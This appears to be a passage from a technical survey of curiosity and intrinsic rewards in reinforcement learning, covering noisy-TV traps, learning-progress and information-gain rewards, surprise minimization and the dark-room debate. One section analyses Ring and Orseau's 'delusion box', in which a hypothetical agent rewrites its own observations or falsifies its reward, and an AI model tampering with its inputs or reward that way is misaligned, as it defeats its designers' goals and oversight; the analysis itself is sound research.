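Burda and colleagues saw no noise trap in any of these games, so they created one in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a task reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Before they added the trap, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, whereas agents with either inverse-model or random features typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

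The inverse model filtered out the white noise in VizDoom but not the television, because the noise changed on every step regardless of the agent's action, while the television changed when the agent pressed the button. A new picture is therefore good evidence that the agent pressed it, so the encoder learns to record the picture. A single feature for "the channel has just changed" would be harmless, but the encoder can't compute it because it processes each observation separately. The inverse model can detect a change only by comparing two sets of features, which must contain enough of each picture to tell them apart. The forward model can't predict those features when the next picture is random.

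Hou and colleagues compared a version of Mountain Car without noise to one where the agent could trigger noise. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and replaced its position and speed with random numbers. They scored each method by the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agent visited. Inverse-model features, which are designed to focus on what the agent controls, had the largest drop of the seven methods, from 90.9 percent coverage without the noise to 12.8 percent with it. RND fell from 45.5 to 28.0 percent. The test is harsh because the car can't move while the agent triggers noise, so the agent also loses a chance to increase coverage at each of those steps. But it was equally harsh for all seven methods.

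Features of this kind therefore protect an agent from noise it only observes, but not from noise it can produce itself, for example by flipping a coin, shuffling cards or changing a channel.

### Errors about reward

The agent can also leave observations aside and explore where it is wrong about reward. Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, took this approach because new sights do not always lead to new rewards. If Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted task reward after action a in state s, their exploration signal is

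|Q(s,a) − (r_task + γ max Q(s′,a′))|

QXplore explores using temporal-difference error, the gap between the total reward the agent expected before an action and what it expects after seeing the reward and the next state s′. One policy seeks task reward and another seeks large errors. Each learns from the other's experience, but the exploration signal never enters the first policy's estimates, so the agent does not have to unlearn a bonus later.

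When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the gap with the error in predicting only the immediate reward, the agent never found any reward. Unlike that error, the gap is also large in states that lead to a surprise several steps later, so it can guide the agent toward the surprise.

QXplore was compared with RND on different kinds of tasks, with five runs each. The two methods did about equally well on a task where a simulated runner received a reward only after moving 5 units forward. QXplore did much better on three tasks where a robot arm had to move an object to a target that changed from episode to episode, and RND beat chance only on the easiest of these. An unfamiliar arm position is equally novel wherever the target is, so rewarding novelty does little to teach the agent that the target matters.

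QXplore also did much better when the task reward was misleading. In a variant of the running task, the runner received 0 per step near the start, −1 farther out, and 100 once it had gone 5 units forward. An agent that only follows the reward stays near the start. QXplore explored the outer region because the penalties there were unexpected, and it soon found the large reward beyond them.

Reward prediction error gives the weakest signal where there are no rewards to predict. In the twenty-room maze, every reward before the goal is zero, so an agent that correctly predicted zero everywhere would have no errors and no reason to explore. In practice, a neural network's predictions are off in unfamiliar states even when the reward is always zero, so the method behaves much like RND. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect it to do no better than a novelty reward in a long chain of states, and perhaps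 worse. Observation prediction error is therefore more useful before the agent has found any reward, especially if the path to the reward leads through new observations. Once the agent has rewards to learn from, reward prediction error is more useful if those rewards depend on a changing goal or lead it away from the goal.

The signal doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it can also draw the agent toward large penalties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn against using it without further constraints where failures have real consequences. Even after QXplore had learned the running task, its exploring policy kept returning to the reward threshold, sometimes stopping just short and sometimes jumping back and forth across it.

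Predicting reward gives some protection from a noisy television. The picture has no effect on the task reward, so an agent that has learned this can predict the reward without predicting the next channel. A network may still mispredict the reward for pictures it has never seen. A slot machine that pays 0 or 1 at random would be as much of a trap as the coin.

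## Rewarding only what can be learned

The coin traps an agent because the reward for prediction error continues after the agent has nothing left to learn. A designer can prevent this in three ways. The designer can reward the agent for reducing its error instead of for the error itself, or subtract from the reward an estimate of the error that will remain after training. The third way is to reward information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in.

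### The corridor and the coin again

In the corridor, learning from the nth visit lowers the squared error from 0.9^n to 0.9^(n+1), a fall of 0.1 × 0.9^n. The coin's squared error stays at 0.25, so the reward is zero whether it equals the fall in error or the error minus the 0.25 that learning can't remove.

| Visit | Corridor: fall in error | Corridor: error above what will remain | Coin, by either measure |
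|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.023 | 0.229 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0 |
| All visits together | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |

The total reward for learning progress in the corridor can't exceed the starting error. If the successive errors are e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, the rewards are (e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃) + …, which add up to the first error minus the last. This limit doesn't hold if the agent isn't penalized when its error rises, because it could then forget the corridor and earn the same rewards again by relearning it.

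Total error above the remaining level has no such cap. In a harder corridor, where each visit removes only 1 percent of the error, progress would still total about 1, but the error above the remaining level would total 99. Rewarding progress therefore draws an agent to what it learns fastest, while rewarding error above the remaining level draws it to what it has the most left to learn.

### Compression and regions

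Schmidhuber's 1991 system measured progress indirectly. One version trained an extra network to predict how each training step would change the world model's output, and used the size of the predicted change as the reward. Where outcomes are noisy, training pushes the output up about as often as down, so Schmidhuber could expect the predicted change to settle near zero.

His later theory measures progress in bits. A compressor is a program that stores the agent's whole history in as little space as possible, and compression progress is the number of bits the agent saves when its compressor improves. Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Storing each digit takes 1,000 bits in total, while storing the rule "alternate, starting with 0" might take 30. The agent gets a reward of 970 bits for discovering the rule, but only once. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips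 can rarely be shortened by much.

The old and new compressors must encode the same history. Otherwise an agent could walk from a noisy room into a quiet one and count the difference as learning. Re-encoding the whole history takes longer as it grows, so the systems Schmidhuber built checked only parts of it.

An agent can learn to expect progress in places it has never visited. In Schmidhuber's example, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. A box containing the digits of π would offer no more progress than a blue box to an agent whose model can't capture the formula behind them.

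In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner measured learning progress more locally. Their robot divided its possible situations and actions into regions, trained a separate predictor in each, and split a region once it had collected enough examples there. It compared each region's average error in a recent window with the average in an earlier one, and favoured regions where the error was falling fastest. Keeping the regions separate prevents a move to an easier region from looking like an improvement, which is also why compression progress is measured on the same history.

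### Small changes in a noisy error

Learning progress is hard to measure when data is noisy, which is where measuring it matters most. Suppose a sensor reading contains random noise with a variance of 1. A perfectly trained model then has an average squared error of 1, but individual squared errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4. To distinguish a fall of 0.01 in the average error from chance, at two standard errors, an agent would have to average about 160,000 readings before the fall and as many after it, and the model would have changed long before the agent had collected them.

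An alternative that needs less computation is to train on one observation and compare the error on that observation before and after. But training moves the prediction toward the latest outcome, even if that outcome was due to chance. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5 for the coin, which comes up 1. An update that removes a tenth of the squared error, as in the corridor, moves the prediction to about 0.526 and lowers the error on that flip from 0.25 to 0.225. The agent records progress of 0.025, although its forecast for the next flip has become slightly worse. The corridor and the coin both now give a tenth of the old reward, so the agent leaves the corridor at about the same visit as before.

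A neural network doesn't reduce error by the same proportion everywhere, so this shortcut can do better in practice. When Bhaskara and Wang tried it in their half-random grid, the agents ended with an average error of 2.94, which was much lower than for agents rewarded for raw error but higher than for agents that moved at random.

Changing how the learner updates its estimates can also reduce the problem. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady et al., 2019) compares 14 intrinsic rewards in a task where the agent repeatedly chooses which of several numbers to observe and estimate. In one version, two of the numbers are noisy, one drifts and one is constant. A learner with a fixed step size keeps adjusting to the noise, so a reward for changes in its estimates never fades. Linke and colleagues therefore used a rule that shrinks the step size when the errors keep changing sign,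 as they do when only noise is left.

With such learners, rewarding the size of each change in the estimate worked reliably. Rewards given only when the error fell could do worse, because a learner tracking a drifting number has to keep learning even when its error stays level. The task has only one state, so it doesn't show how well these rewards guide an agent through a maze.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

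Hou and colleagues deal with the noise by comparing the current error with an average instead of a single earlier error. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring or LPM, uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and an error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The agent repeats these steps:

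1. It takes an action and computes the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. It stores the transition in a replay buffer and the error in a short queue, which held 100 errors in the maze test and 128 in the Atari tests.
3. It receives the error model's prediction minus the current error as its intrinsic reward, or zero if the queue is not yet full.
4. After a fixed number of steps, it trains the dynamics model on the buffer and the error model on the queue.

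The queue contains errors made before the update, so the error model stays one version behind. When the agent faces a screen of static, the error model learns the average error, and the dynamics model keeps making errors around that average. The reward is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but it averages about zero.

For things the agent can learn, the logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportional fall in error. A fall from 0.9 to 0.81 gives the same reward as a fall from 0.0009 to 0.00081, about 0.105 in natural logarithms. In the idealized corridor, every visit would give 0.105 forever, and the starting error would no longer limit the total reward. In a real network, the reward ends when the model can't become any more accurate.

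Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. These two results don't guarantee that a larger reward always means more information, although the paper describes the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. Hou and colleagues also show that comparing against a single earlier error can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information.

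The simplest test of LPM used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both fell to about zero after 150 training steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise variance took about 400 steps to reach that point and temporarily gave a larger reward for the random digits. A method that rewards images unlike those in memory gave the random digits a larger reward throughout.

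In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the similarity method was slightly ahead of LPM without noise, with 1,276 places visited against about 1,269, a figure inferred from LPM's reported average. LPM visited more places than any other method when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). On average, it visited 7.6 percent more places than the next best method.

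LPM's advantage in Mountain Car also depended on noise. Without noise, LPM covered 76.5 percent of the combinations of position and speed, while an ensemble, which rewards disagreement among several models, covered 91.2 percent. When the agent could trigger noise, LPM covered 67.0 percent and the ensemble covered 61.0 percent. LPM lost less coverage than any of the other six methods, but its results varied so much over five runs that its lead over the ensemble is uncertain.

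When a task reward was added, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons on Atari games. When idle actions in Space Invaders produced random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9 percent, while the method that had scored highest on the unmodified game scored nothing. LPM also began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang instead aim for a model that is accurate on everything the agent has visited, not just on the latest observation. The ideal reward for a training step would be the total fall in error over the whole history. Computing it would require running the model on every past observation after every step.

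Over a complete training run, however, most terms cancel. Each visit contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training. The agent can therefore use this reward instead:

r_intrinsic = current error − error that will remain

The result holds in the corridor. After the nth visit, the history contains n visits, and the error on each falls by 0.1 × 0.9^n. The sum of n × 0.1 × 0.9^n over all visits is 9, which equals the total error above the remaining level. The derivation ignores discounting, though an agent can still discount the reward when it learns what to do.

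A second network, the critic, estimates the remaining error, which the agent can't measure in advance. At each step, the agent records the world model's error, trains the model on the new observation, and measures the error again. It trains the critic to predict this second error, then subtracts the critic's estimate from the first error. The critic predicts only one number, compared with 200 pixels for the world model. In the random half of the grid, the critic came within 5 percent of the true remaining error by step 400 of 35,000.

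If the critic's estimate for a noisy cell is too low, the cell keeps giving reward and the agent keeps returning. Each return gives the critic another example, so its estimate rises and the reward disappears. Bhaskara and Wang describe this as a self-correcting loop. The loop works less well when the estimate is too high, because the agent then has no reason to return and give the critic more examples. In the experiment, 30 percent of moves were random, so the agent would sometimes return anyway.

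The critic also predicts the error after the latest update, whereas the derivation calls for the error at the end of training, which can be far lower in a learnable cell. If the critic tracked the error in the corridor perfectly, the agent would be rewarded only for the drop in error from each update, for a total of 0.9 instead of 9. Much of the critic's practical advantage may therefore come from averaging over many visits and similar cells.

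The table gives the grid results, averaged over five runs. The final error covers only the learnable half, and the last column gives the share of steps the agent spent there late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Late steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true remaining error | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a separate average for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
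| RND, using position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Count bonus | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

Curiosity-Critic also learned faster. Its error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND and 34,400 for the one-step reward. But time in the learnable half explains only part of the results. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the count bonus's large error to time wasted on noise, yet agents that moved at random spent even more steps on noise late in training and ended with less than half the error. The order of visits may also affect how well a network learns when it trains on one observation at a time.

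The test was deliberately small, and agents chose moves by comparing neighbouring cells, so it provides little evidence about whether agents can find a distant place worth learning about.

### Why information runs out

Information gain can be computed without measuring prediction errors. The agent keeps a probability for every way the world might be, and its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The information gain from an observation is how much the agent expects that observation to reduce the entropy.

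In the twenty-room maze, an agent that knows one of the four doors in each room is correct, but not which, starts with 2 bits of uncertainty per room, or 40 in all. The first door it tries in a room has a one-in-four chance of being correct, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise, three doors remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits. The random digit in room 5 gives no information once the agent knows that all ten digits are equally likely. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that an agent that maximizes information gain does not treat noise as information.

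The total is bounded for the same reason as in the corridor. If H₀ is the agent's initial entropy and Hₙ its entropy after n observations, then

total expected gain = (H₀ − E[H₁]) + (E[H₁] − E[H₂]) + … = H₀ − E[Hₙ] ≤ H₀

because the entropy of a list of possible worlds can't be negative. A single observation can leave the agent less certain than before, but on average it can't. The maze can therefore give at most 40 bits, whatever order the agent explores it in.

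The average here uses the agent's own beliefs, which could be badly wrong. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends this argument to the true world, as long as the agent gives it some probability from the start. The bound is inversely proportional to that probability. To explore, the agent in this paper lets a human mentor act for an entire episode, with a probability proportional to the expected information gain.

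The expected gain from an episode is at least the probability of exploring times the gain from exploring, and so is at least a constant times the square of that probability. Cohen and colleagues used the fact that the total gain is finite to prove that these squares have a finite expected sum. The rate of exploration therefore falls to zero, but the total amount of exploration can still be infinite, as it is for ε-greedy exploration with ε = 1/t.

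The bound also requires finite initial uncertainty. An agent that thinks a coin could have any bias from 0 to 1 starts with infinitely many possibilities. It gains about 2.7 bits of information about the bias from the first 100 flips and 6.0 from the first 10,000, and the total keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly.

An agent rewarded for gaining information can stop exploring an endless world if its uncertainty is finite, whereas a count bonus would keep rewarding it for visiting new places. Suppose an infinite row of rooms follows one of 1,024 equally likely rules. Once the agent has gained 10 bits, it knows what every unvisited room contains and gets no more reward for entering new ones. If each room instead contains an independent fair bit, the agent can gain 1 bit per room forever. Running out of information removes the agent's reason to go farther but gives it no reason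 to stay near home.

### When information gain stops too soon

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that information-gain bonuses fall to zero once the agent is certain enough about the world. This protects the agent from noise, but the reward can also disappear while it still needs to explore.

According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), information gain falls in proportion to 1/N after N visits, while the amount by which the agent may underestimate an action's future value falls only as 1/√N. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.1 after 100 visits. If the task stays the same and the bonus weight doesn't grow with the number of episodes, the agent can abandon the best action and lose task reward indefinitely. A larger, calibrated bonus prevents this, but its guarantee is no better than the one available from visit counts.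 Calibrated information gain does have an advantage when the task's rewards change over time.

Information gain is also difficult to compute, because a neural network normally has one value for each of its weights, not a probability for every possible world. *VIME* (2016) adds information gain to the reward at each step and identifies computing it as the biggest practical obstacle.

### The alarm

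A reward can favour the wrong experience even when it is calculated perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give the example of a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent must choose one of two modes at the start and cannot switch. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display blank. Play keeps the display active, with digits that the agent controls and colours that are random, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

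The agent already knows the display's rule, so it can learn nothing from the display. Inspection is the better way to explore, because the agent can imitate the display by flipping its own coins but can't reconstruct an answer it skipped in order to play.

Agents that maximize a count bonus nevertheless choose to play whenever they plan over at least 64 steps, because an active display keeps producing all four possible observations, while after inspection almost every observation is the same. Agents rewarded for surprise choose to play at any discount factor. The first observation has 2 bits of surprise in either mode, but the display adds another bit every time it shows a random colour. This is the noisy television problem again, except that an agent that chooses to play also loses its only chance to inspect.

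An agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect if the period is finite or future rewards are discounted. It initially assigns a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, one quarter to it ringing at the first opportunity, one eighth at the second, and so on. These beliefs have an entropy of exactly 2 bits, of which inspection provides 1 bit immediately and listening eventually provides the other.

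But with no discounting and unlimited time, information gain does not favor either mode. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that chose play assigns only about a 0.1 percent chance to the alarm still ringing. Its uncertainty keeps falling toward zero, so it also gains 2 bits in total. Yet it can never rule out a later alarm. If the alarm were set for the thousandth opportunity, the agent would be almost certain of the wrong answer until then.

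### Learning less for more reward

Some rewards for changing beliefs don't measure information. Viteri and colleagues compare an experience that reveals four independent fair bits at once with one that reveals only three of them, one at a time. The four bits give 16 possible worlds, and the rewards depend on how each observation changes the agent's probabilities from q to p.

| Reward for each change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
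|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier, Σ(p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute, Σ\|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger, Σ(√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The absolute and Hellinger rewards measure how far beliefs move. Several small steps can give a larger total than going directly to the answer, even if the agent never reaches it. Viteri and colleagues show that both rewards still favour the slower, incomplete experience when the discount factor is 0.9 or higher. Expected information gain and Brier rewards don't have this problem because their intermediate terms cancel, so their totals depend only on where beliefs begin and end.

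One way of acting is strictly better for exploration than another if the agent can use observations from the first to imitate those from the second as accurately as it likes, but not vice versa. Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a positive prior probability, the strictly better way always has a higher total information gain and a higher total Brier reward.

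The proof uses the smallest of the prior probabilities. If that probability is 0.01, an imitation with an average error of 0.0001 can't have an error above 0.01 in any world. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so their probabilities have no smallest value. An error can therefore stay large in less and less likely worlds while the average falls to zero.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent can learn everything. In another example, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unavailable. Neither choice is strictly better.

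The result also assumes that the agent has a complete list of possible worlds, updates its probabilities exactly, and finds the behaviour with the highest total reward. A neural network that approximates its uncertainty and learns by trial and error could fail to find that behaviour.

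## Balancing novelty against predictability

The rewards described so far all pay an agent for meeting something unfamiliar or for learning. A designer can also do the reverse and reward the agent for staying with what it can predict. Let p(s) be the probability of state s according to a model of the states the agent has seen so far. The two opposed rewards are then

seek surprise: r_intrinsic = −log p(s)

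minimize surprise: r_intrinsic = log p(s)

In work on surprise minimization, the surprise of a state is −log p(s). If p depends only on how often the agent has been in each state, this quantity is closer to novelty as defined earlier. If an agent has spent nine of ten steps in one state and one in another, the first state has a surprise of 0.15 bits and the second 3.3 bits. An agent that seeks surprise goes to the second state, while one that minimizes it goes to the first.

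In the twenty-room maze, a surprise minimizer can stay in room 1, where three of the four doors lead back to it. Minimizing surprise limits the agent's range much more directly than a count bonus or information gain does, because it gives the agent a reason to stay. But an agent that stays there learns nothing useful.

### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle as a general account of life. It holds that organisms survive by staying within a limited set of states, which means keeping their long-run average surprise low. Critics object that an animal following this rule should find a dark, silent room and never leave. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

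Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as on its sensations. A dark room has a low H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves. But the organism minimizes H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m, and the model includes expectations that evolution has built into the organism's body. An animal that expects light and food finds a dark room surprising and leaves, though animals that expect darkness do live in caves.

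Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this makes the principle true by definition. If a model can contain any expectation, minimizing surprise is compatible with almost any behaviour. Sun and Firestone (2020) make the same complaint in *The Dark Room Problem*. For example, the principle would allow the explanation that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. They compare this to the behaviourist B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which could equally explain anything else people do. Hunger doesn't solve the problem by itself, since someone lying in a dark room can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier.

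Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer the dark-room problem by arguing that organisms make optimistic predictions. An organism predicts adequate blood sugar so confidently that when the prediction fails, it looks for food instead of revising the prediction. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily expectation, and they doubt that anyone would stay. Optimistic predictions about friends and hikes might get people out of the room, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, and the theory was supposed to replace wants with predictions. Pessimistic predictions are also a difficulty for the theory, because someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash to try to make that prediction false.

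Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that minimizing prediction error over a long period favours curious actions. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified how long the period is, and that people also replay favourite songs from which they have little left to learn.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, give a formula for how exploration could arise. An agent has a fixed prior over outcomes, in which the outcomes it wants have high probability. It values a policy by how closely the likely outcomes match that prior:

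value = entropy of the likely outcomes + expected log prior probability of the outcome

Suppose the prior gives each of two outcomes a probability of one half. A policy that always leads to the first has a value of 0 − 1 = −1 bit. A policy that leads to each half the time has a value of 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so the agent prefers variety. If the prior instead gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the best policy reaches the first outcome 90 percent of the time.

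The preference for variety comes entirely from the entropy term. The second term is minus the expected surprise, and in the first example it is the same for both policies. An agent that minimized expected surprise alone would have no reason to vary its outcomes, and with the second prior it would always choose the first. Schwartenbeck and colleagues therefore show that a related objective produces exploration, but the amount depends on the prior, and a prior that put all its weight on darkness would keep the agent in the dark room.

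The replies answer the narrow objection, since a surprise minimizer with the right expectations will leave. But those expectations then explain most of why it leaves, and a designer who wants an agent to explore would have to specify them, much as one specifies a task reward.

The routines of animals and people don't prove that they value predictability for its own sake either. *It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error*, a forum comment, points out that almost any agent seems to prefer predictability once it has learned its environment, because it keeps steering toward the same results. An agent that has mastered the twenty-room maze takes the same twenty doors in every episode, even if it cares only about the goal. An observer could test for a real preference by offering the agent two equally good routes, one lined with random pictures. Only an agent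 that valued predictability for its own sake would have a reason to avoid the pictures.

### Keeping order in an unstable world

A surprise minimizer can learn a lot if its surroundings change whenever it does nothing. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) call such environments unstable. Their agent fits a simple probability model to the states of the current episode and receives log p(s) as its reward for each new state. The policy also gets the model's parameters as input, so the agent can plan for how its actions change what will count as familiar.

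In one illustration, a robot stands outdoors in changing weather and can build a shelter. Suppose the weather causes 3 bits of surprise per step, building takes ten steps at 6 bits each, and a familiar shelter causes none. Building then adds 30 bits compared with standing outside for those ten steps, and ten steps indoors make up for it if the robot doesn't discount the future. To minimize surprise over a longer period, the robot therefore has to do something new first.

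In Tetris, pieces keep piling up in new arrangements unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training with no task reward, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and lost no games, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded by RND or the intrinsic curiosity module got worse over time because they built increasingly varied heaps. In two Doom scenarios, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, whereas novelty rewards made it jump off.

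Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they were unstable, and they measured the instability. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered the entropy of the visited states by 11.9 compared with random play, while RND raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL lowered it by 2.9 and RND raised it by 17.2. For this reason, they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. Minimizing surprise and seeking novelty each teach skills in environments where the state they reward, stability or variety, is hard to achieve.

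Instability also weakens the limit on how far a surprise minimizer explores, because the place it can keep predictable may be far from where it started. In the HauntedHouse task, enemies pursue the agent, and a safe room lies beyond doors whose positions change every episode. With help from a count bonus during training, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less later.

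### Supplying one's own input

The agent might also find that altering its observations is an easier way to make them predictable than controlling the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argue that an idealized agent that receives a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation will program the box to produce a predictable sequence and ignore the world.

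The argument depends on how many mistakes a learner makes. The agent starts with a prior probability for every possible world, and each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability. It therefore makes about −log₂(p) errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability p. If worlds with a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/8, the agent needs about three errors to conclude that it has one. If the exact world it is in has a prior of 2^−1000, identifying that world might take a thousand. The agent can therefore start using the box long before it understands the rest of its world, and further observations of the real world would only risk more errors.

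This is a dark room that the agent builds for itself. Friston's reply doesn't help because the agent has no fixed expectations about what it should observe, so nothing makes the box's output surprising. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, since it can't learn about the world from a sequence it wrote.

Agents rewarded for reaching a goal or for collecting an external reward would use the box too, so the problem isn't specific to prediction. But the reward collector only has to falsify its reward and can still see everything else, whereas the predictor has to replace its observations. Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, for agents with unlimited computing power. A real agent might never discover such a shortcut, although an agent that can close its eyes or switch off a camera already has a simple one.

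### Agents with both drives

The two drives can work together if they use different records. In the experiments by Berseth and colleagues, the novelty bonus compared a state with everything the agent had experienced, while the surprise penalty covered only the current episode. Adding the novelty bonus helped the humanoid find a better way to stay on a moving treadmill. It gave no benefit at the cliff or on a pedestal, where the agent had already found good ways to keep its balance.

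*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) splits the drives for novelty and predictability between two policies that take turns controlling one agent. The Explore policy acts first, and the Control policy is then rewarded for predictable observations during its turn. Explore receives the negative of that reward, which encourages it to leave the agent in situations that Control can't make predictable.

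Their purpose was to avoid the noisy-TV problem. If each state produces its own observations, the entropy of what the agent sees splits into two parts:

entropy of observations = average noise within states + entropy of the states visited

An agent can maximize the total by seeking noise instead of visiting many states. If it could divide its time freely, it would spend time in each state in proportion to e^h, where h is the entropy of the noise there. With nine quiet rooms and one screen that shows 100 equally likely pictures, it would spend 100/109 of its time, or 92 percent, at the screen.

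In the two-policy game, Explore gets no reward from the screen if Control can walk away from it. Explore can still get reward from noise if Control can't leave a noisy region during its turn. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the game leads to full coverage of the states under certain assumptions, including one about how densely quiet states are spread through the environment. They report that the agent explored better than RND, SMiRL and two other methods, and scored higher on Atari and Doom tasks without training on the task rewards.

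Alternating on a fixed schedule makes an agent spend time on both drives even where only one is useful, and Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) describe training by competition as unstable. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, they instead let the agent choose before each episode whether to seek or minimize surprise. The agent favours whichever drive has produced the larger percentage change in the entropy of its experience, relative to random behaviour. They treat a large change in either direction as a sign of control over the environment.

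In a static maze, the adaptive agent settled on seeking surprise and learned to find the goal. An agent that could only minimize surprise stood still, so the dark-room problem is practical as well as philosophical. In Tetris, the adaptive agent chose to minimize surprise and learned to survive. In a third environment, butterflies moved at random, so catching them made the scene more predictable. On a large map, the adaptive agent chose to minimize surprise and caught more than half of them without any reward for it.

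Control over entropy is only a rough proxy for useful behavior. When Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with butterflies, the agent learned to avoid them. Random movement already caught most of the butterflies, so the agent could differ from it most easily by catching none. In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the agent scored about as well as one trained on the task reward. In the simplified Seaquest and Space Invaders, agents trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as random agents, so entropy was little help in learning the task.

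*Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) describes a different design, in which boredom is part of the search for novelty. One model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a second predicts it without knowing the action. As the second model's predictions approach the first's, the agent's actions become predictable and it gets "bored". Its reward is how much the gap between the models has just shrunk, a form of learning progress, so it has to find new actions that widen the gap again. Yu and colleagues found that agents with this mechanism built better models of their surroundings than variants without it.

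### Interest in the middle

An agent could prefer things that are neither very familiar nor very strange, instead of combining two drives. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people like moderate novelty and complexity best, so a graph of interest against novelty would be an inverted U. In 2012, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin found a similar pattern in infants. They showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events on a screen and used a statistical learner to calculate how improbable each event was. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

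Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, derive both this pattern and plain novelty-seeking from one assumption, which is that curiosity prepares people for what they will need to know. Suppose someone has had h exposures to an item, such as a question and its answer. Their chance of knowing the right response is

c = 1 − e^(−h)

If p is the probability that the item will come up in future, the knowledge is worth p · c. The benefit of a little more exposure is the derivative of this value:

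curiosity = p · e^(−h)

The result depends on how p relates to h. If past exposure doesn't predict future need, p is the same for every item and curiosity is highest for new ones. If the items a person has met often are also the ones they will need often, p is proportional to h, and curiosity is proportional to h · e^(−h).

| Exposure h | Chance of knowing the response | Curiosity, need unrelated to exposure | Curiosity, need proportional to exposure |
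|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The values in the last column form an inverted U that peaks at one exposure. Taken literally, they mean that curiosity about something entirely new is zero, so an agent following them would need some other reason to explore it for the first time.

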